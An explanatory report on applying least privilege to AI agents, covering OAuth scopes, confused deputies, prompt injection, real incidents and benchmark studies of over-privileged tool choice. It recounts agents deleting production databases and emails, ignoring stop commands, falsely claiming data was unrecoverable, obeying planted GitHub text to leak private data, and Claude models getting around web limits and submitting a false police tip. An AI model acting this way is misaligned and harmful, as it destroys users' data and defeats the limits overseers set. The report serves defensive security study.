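# Least privilege for software agents that act for people: narrow and broad access where the stakes are high

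## What does least privilege mean when software acts for a person?

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a program or person should hold only the access the job needs. Engineers have applied it to employees, servers and ordinary programs for half a century, and the question of how to apply it now arises again with AI agents. An agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions in other systems through tools. People and companies now connect agents to email, bank accounts, medical records and the computers that run a business. An agent usually has no account of its own at the bank or the clinic, so it borrows authority from its user, the person or organisation it acts for. Lending that authority is called delegation. How much authority a user should lend, and for how long, remains an open question.

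In their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder gave the standard statement of the principle, that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage a program can do through accident or error. Limiting privileges also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses one. The principle was one of eight, which they offered as warnings, not absolute rules. When a design breaks one, somebody should look for problems and either deal with them or establish that they don't matter. Two of the others apply directly to agents. A system should refuse access by default, and it should check every access when it happens instead of relying on an earlier check.

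How much access least privilege allows depends largely on what counts as a "job", which the principle doesn't define. "Pay this month's electricity bill" is a job, and so is "look after the household's money". An agent needs two or three permissions for the first and nearly every permission the bank offers for the second, and both grants satisfy the principle as written. Anyone who wants the principle to restrict agents therefore has to say how large a task may be.

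### Credentials, tokens and scopes

A computer system grants access when it receives a credential, which is a password, key or token that it accepts as proof that access is allowed. A password is the crudest kind, because whoever has it can usually do everything the account holder can do. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems that arise when people give their passwords to other companies' software. The software has to store the password. It gets far more access than it needs, and the owner cannot limit that access to part of the account or to a period of time. The owner can cut off one company only by changing the password, which cuts off all of them. A break-in at any of them exposes everything the password protects.

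OAuth, the technical standard that Hardt's document defines, replaces the shared password with a token. When an agent needs to use a bank account, it usually sends the user to the bank's own sign-in page, where the user signs in and approves the request. The bank then issues the agent an access token, a string of characters that stands for a particular scope and lifetime. The scope is the list of actions and data that the credential permits. The agent presents the token with each request, and the bank checks it before carrying the request out. The agent never receives the password. The bank is the platform here, meaning the service that holds the account or data and determines which credentials it accepts.

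*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as one operation on one resource, so reading a code repository and writing to it are separate permissions. A grant is the decision that confers permissions, and a credential is what lets the agent use them. An agent's effective authority is everything it can cause to happen, including through credentials stored in its tools. This authority can exceed what the user saw on an approval screen.

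### Five ways for access to be narrow

A grant can limit the data an agent can reach, the operations it can perform, the amounts involved, how long its access lasts, and its right to pass that access on. These limits are largely independent, so a grant can be tight on one and loose on the rest.

The most familiar limits are on data and operations. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries co-wrote, gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Even if the bot can't change any entries, it has access to too much data. An email assistant that can write to any inbox can reach too much data and perform too powerful an operation.

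Amounts are harder to limit with ordinary tools. As *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out, a conventional scope can let an agent call "transfer" but cannot limit it to sending $100 to Bob. When making a payment, the user cares mostly about the sum and the payee. A newer extension of OAuth can include these values, but according to the paper, each payment then needs separate approval.

Someone who has been given access to a thing may in turn authorise somebody else, which Saltzer and Schroeder called propagation. When an agent passes some of its access to another agent, this is usually called re-delegation. It matters because some agents create sub-agents to handle parts of a job. The six agencies recommend that no agent start an unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a record of the chain. However, limits on re-delegation don't stop an agent from passing on information it has already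 read. In an example from the 1975 paper, a client must show a tax adviser her income but wants to stop him passing the figures to a firm that compiles mailing lists. She can't do that by withdrawing his access to the file after he has read it.

### An agent that pays the household bills

Suppose a household uses an agent to find bills in its email and pay them from a bank account. This month's electricity bill is $120. The user could give the agent either of two grants at the bank.

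| | Grant A | Grant B |
|---|---|---|
| Data | every account, statement and saved payee behind the login | the balance of one account |
| Operations | 40, including transfers, new payees and changes of address | 2: check the balance, pay the electricity company |
| Amount | the bank's own limits | $120 in total |
| Time | 90 days (2,160 hours) | 15 minutes (0.25 hours) |
| Passing on | anyone who obtains the login can use it | not permitted |
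| Permission-hours | 86,400 | 0.5 |

Grant A is the full bank login, which the user changes after 90 days. It is standing access, meaning that it stays valid between tasks. Grant B is task-bound access, which covers only what one task needs and ends when the task does. The last row shows permission-hours, the number of permitted operations multiplied by the hours they stay available. Grant A has 40 × 2,160 = 86,400 permission-hours, and Grant B has 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Grant A's total is 172,800 times Grant B's because it permits 20 times as many operations and lasts 8,640 times as long.

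The figures are illustrative, and they measure opportunity for misuse, not expected harm. Estimating harm would also require knowing how often people try to misuse such access, how often they succeed, and how much damage each operation can do. The gap in breadth is plausible, though. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service where programmers store code. With a common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can reach. It needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues in one repository.

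The same paper proposes a more careful version of this arithmetic called authority-time, which sums the authority an agent holds above its normal baseline over the length of a task. The units of authority can be weighted, and the paper suggests 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, so that an hour of power to change who controls an account counts for more than an hour of looking at it. The paper states that a cap on authority-time limits exposure but not harm, since a disclosure can take seconds. It concludes that where nobody could undo a misuse, the system should forbid the authority or require approval for each use.

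### Narrow is not the same as short-lived

Narrowness and brevity are separate properties, though Grant B has both. The full login for 15 minutes comes to 40 × 0.25 = 10 permission-hours, while Grant B's two operations, extended to 90 days, come to 4,320. The short login is still more dangerous, because a thief could use it to empty the account in those 15 minutes. Under the long, narrow grant, the worst outcome is that the electricity company receives its $120 at the wrong time and someone watches the balance for three months. The long grant would be considerably worse if the limit applied to each payment instead of the total, since the agent could then pay $120 repeatedly.

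The breadth of an agent's access mostly determines how much harm a single misuse can do, and the duration determines how many chances there are for misuse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and access between sessions, describes the corresponding failures separately. In the first, a token remains valid after the consent behind it has ended. In the second, an agent reuses a scope that someone granted for a different operation. Shortening a token's lifetime addresses the first failure but does little to prevent reuse while the token is still valid.

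An agent can also keep its access after a short-lived token expires. OAuth allows a platform to issue a refresh token along with the access token, and Hardt explains that software can exchange the refresh token for a new access token when the old one expires. An agent with 15-minute access tokens and a refresh token that lasts a year has, in practice, a year of access.

Ending a token may not end what the agent did with it, either, so a time limit on access is only as effective as the limits on what the agent can start during that time. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that a token may already have been used to create another token or start a lasting job, and cancelling the original stops neither. If a bank interpreted "pay the electricity company" to include setting up a monthly payment, the agent could set one up in the fourteenth minute, and money would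 keep leaving the account long after Grant B had expired.

A time limit may also not match the length of the task. The agent might make the payment in one minute, leaving 14 minutes of unneeded access, or the bank's systems might be slow and access might expire before the payment finishes. The six agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, which is a better goal but requires a way to recognise completion.

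### What changes when the software is an agent

For decades, banks have let programs move money through standing orders, which pay the same sum to the same payee each month. An engineer can work out what permissions such a program needs by reading its code. An agent, however, is given a goal and chooses its steps as it goes. When asked to pay an electricity bill, it may look for the bill in the inbox, fail to find it, try the company's website and end up resetting a password there. Because these steps aren't set in advance, nobody can be fully confident of listing every permission the agent will need, and the easy response is to grant broad access. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, finds that many companies do roughly this, giving an agent a fixed set of credentials covering everything an employee in the same role might ever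 need. Even permissions the current task doesn't need therefore remain open to misuse.

An agent that is free to choose its steps can also reach the goal in a way its user would have refused. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates because they cause reboots. No attacker is involved, and the agent stays within its permissions.

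It also becomes harder to say who is responsible for an action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues observe in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) that the user who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different parties. A bank, for example, sees that the token is valid but not whether the payment has anything to do with what the user asked for. Surapani and colleagues therefore want each action to be checked against the task, instead of a single check when the agent receives its credential.

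Agents also read text from strangers as part of their work. The same paper notes that an agent needs permission to read an email inbox, where anybody can leave instructions for it. Agents also work quickly, and the six agencies warn that agent activity can outpace human monitoring and produce logs too large and repetitive for anyone to pick out what matters. A person who checks the bank statement on Sunday will find a bad payment only after it has been made.

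### The confused deputy

Security engineers named one of the resulting problems, the confused deputy, long before AI agents existed. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has less. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. The accident involved a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there. It also let customers name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

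The customer had no right to access that file, but did not break into anything. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the customer's, and no way to keep them apart. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody added the permission.

Least privilege would have partly helped. The compiler needed access to one file but had access to a whole directory, so a narrower licence would have saved the billing records. But Hardy points out that the statistics file needed protection too. If a customer had named that file for their output, the compiler would have overwritten it even under the narrowest licence that let it do its job. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" for a particular object. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead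 of a name, and the compiler would use that ticket to write the customer's output and its own ticket to write the statistics.

The six agencies' guidance gives a version that involves an agent. A company gives an agent broad permission to write files so it can install software updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which the employee could not have done directly.

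### Prompt injection

That employee at least had a legitimate way to give the agent orders. An attacker using prompt injection doesn't need one. Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, which the agent then obeys as if its user had written it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

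Web developers faced a similar flaw in the 1990s, when attackers typed database commands into web forms. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models offer no such separation. The user's request and the stranger's email reach the model as one run of text, from which it predicts what comes next. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection. Filters and training can make attacks rarer. For attacks that still get through, he advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to limit the tools accordingly, with safeguards that do not depend on the model. Such limits keep working after an injection succeeds, which is probably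 the strongest reason to apply least privilege to agents.

In the household example, suppose the agent receives an email that looks like a bill and follows hidden instructions in it to send the savings to an account abroad. Under Grant A, the bank receives a permitted request from a valid login and may well pay. Under Grant B, the bank refuses because the electricity company is the only payee on the grant.

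Some risk remains because the agent can still read the balance. If it can also send email, instructions in the hidden text might lead it to send that balance to a stranger. Security writers call the combination of private data, untrusted text and a channel to the outside the "lethal trifecta", and Parkinson and colleagues stress that the danger comes from holding all three together. Each permission may look harmless on its own, so a narrow grant at the bank only partly protects the user if the agent has other grants elsewhere.

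### Where the stakes are high

A high-impact action is one that can cause serious or irreversible loss. Most of the cases that matter here involve payments, health records, official filings, production systems, or messages sent in someone's name. Money paid to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. With health records, reading alone can cause harm, because a disclosure can't be undone. Official filings, such as tax returns and benefit claims, commit the person whose name is on them. Production systems are the live computers and databases that a business and its customers depend on, so a deletion there can halt the work of both. Messages sent in someone's name are high-impact because the recipient will take them as that person's word.

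An action's context alone does not determine its risk. Checking a clinic's opening hours is not high-impact, and a $120 payment to the electricity company is a small risk by itself, though the login used to make it is a large one. The six agencies suggest classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and want a person to approve in advance any high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They say designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

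Their broader, more restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice, after an agent had removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what they wanted. Following that advice strictly would keep agents out of all five contexts, and the household would keep paying its electricity bill itself. The advice is less useful to a household that has decided to use the agent anyway and must choose between Grant A and Grant B.

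## What harm has over-broad access caused?

In an ordinary month, an agent can pay the household's electricity bill equally well with the full bank login or the $120 grant. The case for the narrower grant depends on what happens when something goes wrong. Several incidents involving agents and connected apps are now public in enough detail to examine.

The cases below are judged by whether narrower access that still let the agent do its job would have prevented the damage. It isn't enough that less access would have prevented it, since an agent with no access can't delete anything. Some of the cases meet this test clearly, some only in part, and a few hardly at all. They are also weak evidence of how common such losses are, because each became public for its own reasons. A founder complained on X, a researcher described her own mistake, and a company investigated a theft.

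### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working as a coding agent on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where engineers test changes before customers see them. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, says the agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. To do that, it looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The volume held the production database, and a single request from the agent deleted it in nine seconds.

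On Saturday morning people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had confirmed that the missing data was recovered. Cooper said the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. The lasting loss to PocketOS and its customers was most of a weekend, so Crane's long post, written before the recovery, overstates it.

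Crane and Railway agree that the token was far too powerful, but they disagree about why. Crane had created it to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service. He says nothing in Railway's process warned him that it could also delete volumes. He also claims that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token gave full control. Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says customers could create a token for a whole account, one workspace, one project or a single environment within a project, and outside apps could use OAuth, with finer permissions. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, the broadest of these options. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token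 with more access than the work required.

Crane seems to be wrong that Railway's tokens couldn't be narrowed at all. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, which differ in which projects they reach. But Crane may well be right that he couldn't get the limit he needed, a token that could change a domain but not delete a volume. Abdelwahab mentions none apart from the OAuth route, which Railway designed for other companies' apps.

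Restricting the token to one project might not have prevented the deletion, because a token for managing customer-facing web addresses probably has to reach the production project. Limiting the operations the token allowed would have prevented it. A time limit might have as well, because the token was long-lived and the agent wasn't doing domain work that Friday.

PocketOS could also have limited the agent's access earlier, by confining it to the files its task involved. The agent would then not have found the token, which nobody had given it but somebody had left in a file it could read. Parkinson and colleagues count such stored credentials as part of an agent's effective authority. The PocketOS case illustrates why, since a review of only the permissions the company had knowingly given Cursor would have missed the token.

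Part of the damage had little to do with access. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the agent used an older route through Railway's API (the interface that programs use to send it commands), and that route deleted volumes immediately. The request also made the backups look unavailable. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to both the old route and the backups. If it had done so before April, the same agent with the same token would have caused an hour of disruption instead of a weekend of it. A backup that PocketOS kept outside Railway would also have helped.

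Crane had also given the agent written safety rules. When he asked it afterwards why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands without being asked. Crane calls this a confession in his title, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked for an explanation will write a plausible one whatever happened earlier. His practical conclusion is better supported. He argues that written rules are only advice to a model, and that enforcement belongs in the token system and in the code that handles deletions.

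Railway now steers agents towards a connection with short-lived tokens, which the user can restrict to chosen workspaces and projects. Abdelwahab writes that an agent cannot go rogue because this connection offers only a fixed set of tools. That seems too strong, because the agent in April used a token in a file, and the new connection does nothing about old tokens that customers have left in files.

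### Instructions used in place of limits

Nine months earlier, a similar accident had happened to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs applications from plain-language requests. More than a week into the trial, the agent deleted his application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and it worked.

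The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation. Replit's agent did its development work on the same database that held the application's live data, and the freeze did not change its permission to modify that database. A limit on data would have prevented the loss and barely hindered the work, because an agent can build and test software on a copy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and announced that the service would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan changes without making them, which is a limit on operations. The product offered Lemkin neither option at the time.

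The agent's false statement about recovery would have made a recoverable deletion permanent if Lemkin had believed it. Access limits can't prevent an agent from being wrong about what it has done, so users need a way to check its actions without relying on it.

In February 2026 an agent lost its instructions while working through its user's email. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent she ran on a home computer. According to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails*, she asked it to suggest what to delete or archive from her crowded inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages quickly and kept going when she sent commands from her phone to stop, so she had to run to the computer.

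The probable cause was compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the agent software replaces earlier material with a shorter summary. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue's main inbox was apparently large enough to trigger this. The summary seems to have left out her instruction. The same "Check with me" prompts had worked in an earlier pilot (Fortune, 2026). She had also removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, though she acknowledged that she might have missed one.

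Accounts differ on how many emails an OpenClaw agent deleted from Summer Yue's inbox. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports more than 200. The researcher Kate Crawford said at a trade fair in Barcelona that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry records only an attempt to delete emails. Çıtak's figure is the most specific and seems the most likely, but nobody has published a full accounting.

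The agent's memory was at fault, and an agent that had kept the instruction would presumably have asked first. But the job was to suggest deletions, which requires only permission to read. With read-only access, the lost instruction would have led to nothing worse than some unhelpful suggestions. Yue's instruction was lost because it shared a limited space with the emails, which crowded it out. The mail service stores the agent's permissions separately, so compaction can't affect them.

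If Yue wanted the agent to delete messages once she had approved them, as the words "confirm before acting" suggest, it did need permission to delete. A limit of, say, twenty deletions a day would have kept the loss small but made the agent nearly useless for clearing a crowded inbox. The better remedy would have been for the mail service or the agent's surrounding software to block any deletion until she clicked to confirm it. A time limit would hardly have helped, because the whole episode was over in minutes.

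### The stolen Drift tokens

Those three cases involved no attacker, but in August 2025 thieves used access that hundreds of companies had delegated to Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift belongs to Salesloft, a sales software company. Many of the companies using Drift had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. The connections used OAuth, so Drift held a token for each company.

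Thieves stole those tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by threat intelligence staff at Google, traces their activity from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves first ran queries that counted the records of each type in a company's Salesforce system, and then exported records in bulk. One query asked for up to 10,000 cases, Salesforce's term for customer support requests. They then searched the exported material for more credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud service. Larsen and colleagues think the thieves were mainly after these credentials. Support requests can contain them because people with a technical problem often paste in whatever the support staff might need.

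The thieves presented valid tokens and received the access those tokens permitted. The chatbot did not malfunction, nobody tricked it, and there was no flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

Narrower grants could not have prevented the theft of the tokens, but they could have made the tokens much less useful. A website chatbot plausibly needs to check whether a visitor is already a customer and to record new sales leads, but most companies' chatbots probably don't need to read thousands of support requests. Limiting which data the chatbot could read would therefore have protected the records the thieves wanted most, at least for companies that used Drift only for sales. Even where the chatbot had a legitimate reason to read support requests, a cap on the number of records it could read per hour would have helped, since no conversation with a visitor requires reading 10,000 of them.

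A narrow grant limited the harm in one part of the same incident. The thieves also took tokens for Drift's email connection and on 9 August used them to read mail from what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens worked only for accounts that somebody had specifically connected to Drift, so the thieves could not use them to read anyone else's mail in the same company.

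Time limits seem less useful here because a chatbot has to answer visitors at any hour, so Drift needed some form of continuing access. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the thieves took refresh tokens as well as access tokens. Refresh tokens can be used to get new access tokens, so shortening the lifetime of the access tokens alone would have achieved little. Issuing a separate token for each conversation, limited to one visitor's record, would have been a real improvement, though a thief inside Drift's systems might still have been able to request such tokens.

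Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect the two services but did not mention the token theft (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google published its warning on 26 August and two days later advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. The delay mattered because cancelling the tokens did not cancel the passwords and cloud keys that the thieves had found in the stolen records. Each affected company had to find and replace those itself.

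Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. This figure, often the headline number for the theft, is an investigator's count of organisations that may have been exposed. It does not show how many of them lost data, how much they lost, or whether anybody used the stolen credentials.

### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known case of an app with more access than its purpose needed predates AI agents. In 2013 and 2014, Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, ran a personality quiz as a Facebook app, which around 270,000 people installed. Facebook's rules at the time let an app request data about a user's friends as well as the user. Facebook later estimated that information on up to 87 million people had reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

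The personality quiz needed answers only from the people taking it. If Facebook had blocked apps from collecting data about users' friends, as it did in 2015, the quiz would still have worked, and nearly all of the 87 million people affected would have been spared. Facebook's terms already forbade Kogan to pass the data on, but he did so anyway. Facebook could not enforce the ban once the data was on somebody else's computer, much as the client in Saltzer and Schroeder's example could not stop her tax adviser from repeating her income.

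### A planted issue on GitHub

An attacker who can write to an agent may not need to steal its token. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with an agent connected to GitHub. The researchers used accounts they had set up themselves, so nobody lost anything, but the demonstration covered the full path from planted text to disclosed data.

The user in the demonstration had a public code repository and several private ones, and the agent held a token that gave it access to all of them. The attacker opened an issue in the public repository. An issue is a note reporting a bug or requesting a change, and almost anyone can write one on a public repository. In this one, the attacker asked for more information about the repository's author, including their other projects. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, the agent read the attacker's text, acted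 on it by reading the private repositories, and put what it found into a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could read it. The disclosed details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move abroad.

The agent was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The attacker could write to the public repository but couldn't read the private ones. The agent had permission to do both, so GitHub had no reason to refuse its requests. The incident also had all three elements of the "lethal trifecta", with the public repository as the channel for sending data out.

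Access limited to the public repository would have prevented the disclosure. The user's request concerned only that repository, so this is one of the clearest cases in which narrower access would have avoided harm. Read-only access would also have blocked this route, though the user might reasonably have wanted the agent to fix the problems it found. A short-lived token would have made no difference, because the agent did everything within a single session.

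Limiting an agent's access to what a task needs works for a single request. But a programmer who uses the same agent for a private project that afternoon has to give it access to private code, and if text planted that morning is still in the agent's memory, that code is at risk. Invariant Labs suggested restricting an agent to one repository per session. This treats each session as one task and ends the access when the session ends.

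### Anthropic's agents on real websites

In all of the cases so far, somebody had given the agent or app too much access or had left that access within reach. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models that had little delegated authority but acted on other people's systems anyway. It reports four kinds of behaviour. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

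On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a form to the Philadelphia police with a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all the cases minimal. The police responded that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

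In another case, Claude requested a token for a database of vote counts that Georgia normally charges people to query (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*). The counts were publicly available totals, and Claude neither saw nor changed any voter's registration record.

Whether narrower access would have prevented these incidents depends on what counts as access. Claude had no account with the police or the state of Georgia that anyone could have restricted, but an open internet connection with the ability to fill in forms is itself a broad permission. The case that narrower access would have helped is fairly strong for the police tip, because Anthropic could have given the model a list of practice websites, or let it prepare a form without sending it, and still learned most of what it could from such a test. The case is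 weaker for the Georgia data, because a model meant to collect information from the web would have needed to reach pages much like that one. The link-shortening cases are the most difficult for any proposal to rely on limits, because Anthropic had set a limit and Claude found a way around it.

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. This limits some of those evaluations, in which Anthropic deliberately turns on internet access to grade Claude on real tasks. Anthropic also says that the new tools block every case in the report, which is encouraging, but it already knew about those cases. A better test would be whether the tools catch behaviour that nobody has yet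 seen.

The report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected, so it can't support a rate. According to Rijo, Anthropic's staff began in July 2026 with transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations, then widened the search to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. They first looked for incidents as serious as the ones Anthropic had disclosed in the summer, found none, and then searched for milder ones. The review was still going on when the report came out. Anthropic did give totals for an earlier review, which checked 141,006 evaluation runs and found three in which Claude had reached the open internet from inside a test (Fortune, 2026). Both sets of findings depend on what the company chose to search for and which runs it had reviewed by then.

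Crane's post also calls for caution, but for a different reason. He lists several earlier incidents in which Cursor's agent deleted users' files or ignored an order to stop, taken from press coverage and complaints on the company's forum. They are worth following up, but Crane chose them as an angry customer, and he doesn't report how many people used Cursor without trouble.

Narrow grants offer even less protection against an agent that breaks through the limits around it. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents exceeded the access they had been given. Reducing the access they were formally granted would not by itself have stopped them.

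### Limited access against short access

These incidents are much stronger evidence for limiting what an agent can reach and do than for limiting how long its access lasts. In the Replit and OpenClaw cases and in the GitHub demonstration, the agent did the damage while working on a task its user had given it, when even a properly timed credential would have been valid. Expiry would have helped PocketOS, where a token still worked after the task it was made for had ended. It might have helped Drift's customers, but only if the refresh tokens had expired too.

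That could partly reflect which incidents become public. An agent that empties an inbox while its owner watches makes news immediately. A forgotten token does no visible harm until somebody finds it, and the owner may never connect the eventual theft with an approval given a year earlier. Even so, limiting what the agents could reach and change would have prevented more of these losses than shortening how long their access lasted.

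It also matters whether the user could have granted narrower access at the time. Yue's task needed only read permission. Crane could have chosen a token for a single project, if Railway had made that choice clear, but perhaps not one restricted to domains. Lemkin had no separate development database to give the agent, because Replit had not yet built that feature. Advice to grant less access would have been sound but of little use to Crane and Lemkin, because the important decision was the platform's.

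## How often do agents go beyond the access a task needs?

Incidents in the news can't show how often agents go beyond the access they need, because nobody counts the uneventful tasks. Researchers have measured three things: how much access goes unused, whether agents pick more powerful tools than they need, and whether they act outside what the user allowed. The household's agent could do badly on one of these and well on the others. With the full bank login, it can perform 38 operations that paying the electricity bill doesn't require, even if it never uses them. It might pay the right bill with an administrator's tool when the ordinary payment tool would do. Or it might use the ordinary tool to pay a bill the user had told it not to pay.

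### Access that nobody uses

The largest count concerns ordinary software, not AI agents. In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (2022), Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 GitHub repositories. A workflow is a script that runs automatically when something happens in a repository, for example to test new code when a programmer submits it. They classed 99.8% of these workflows as over-privileged because they could change the repository's code when they should only have been able to read it.

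That number mostly reflects a default setting. GitHub gave workflows write access unless somebody turned it off, whereas GitLab required programmers to set it up. Koishybayev and colleagues also relied on the general rule that workflows can do most of their work without changing the code, so some presumably did need write access.

In February 2023, GitHub made read-only access the default for new organisations but left existing ones as they were (GitHub, 2023). That June, it reported that a significant number of workflows still had write access they didn't need (GitHub, 2023). The 99.8% figure is therefore out of date, but many people evidently keep whatever access they start with. Parkinson and colleagues cite a similar finding from cloud computing, where accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Microsoft published that finding in a post about its own identity products.

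The nearest equivalent for agents is *SkillScope* (2026), which covers 68,312 skills, add-ons that equip an agent for a particular kind of job. It confirmed over-privilege in 6,590 of them, or 9.6%. This rate isn't directly comparable with the one for GitHub workflows, because *SkillScope* counted actions that went beyond the user's task, such as collecting too much data or sending it elsewhere, while the GitHub study counted permissions whether or not anything used them.

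### Choosing a more powerful tool

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use excess power when they have it. Each of their 544 scenarios gives an agent a task and six simulated tools, any of which could do the whole job. Three are ordinary and three carry more power than the task needs. In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's listed manager. It can use the personnel system, write directly to the company database, or change every corporate directory at once with master credentials.

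The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a maintenance notice, but a second call works. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool while an ordinary one remained untried. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

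Most over-privileged choices followed an error. GPT-5.2 made such a choice in 53 scenarios. It went straight to a powerful tool in 5 of them, tried one ordinary tool first in 13, and tried two first in 35.

In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They also ran three small models without the errors. One of these, Qwen3-8B, used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios without the errors and 70.4% with them. Real tools do fail, but seldom three in a row on the first try, so the everyday rate for a model like this is probably closer to 8.1%.

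The result also depends on what counts as over-privileged. The original definition doesn't count an agent's use of a powerful tool if the agent has already tried each ordinary tool once, even though retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also counted every scenario in which the agent used a powerful tool at any point. The table gives percentages of the 544 scenarios.

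| Model | Too early, original study | Too early, rerun | At any point, rerun | Finished without a powerful tool, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 5.7 | 16.0 | 50.9 |
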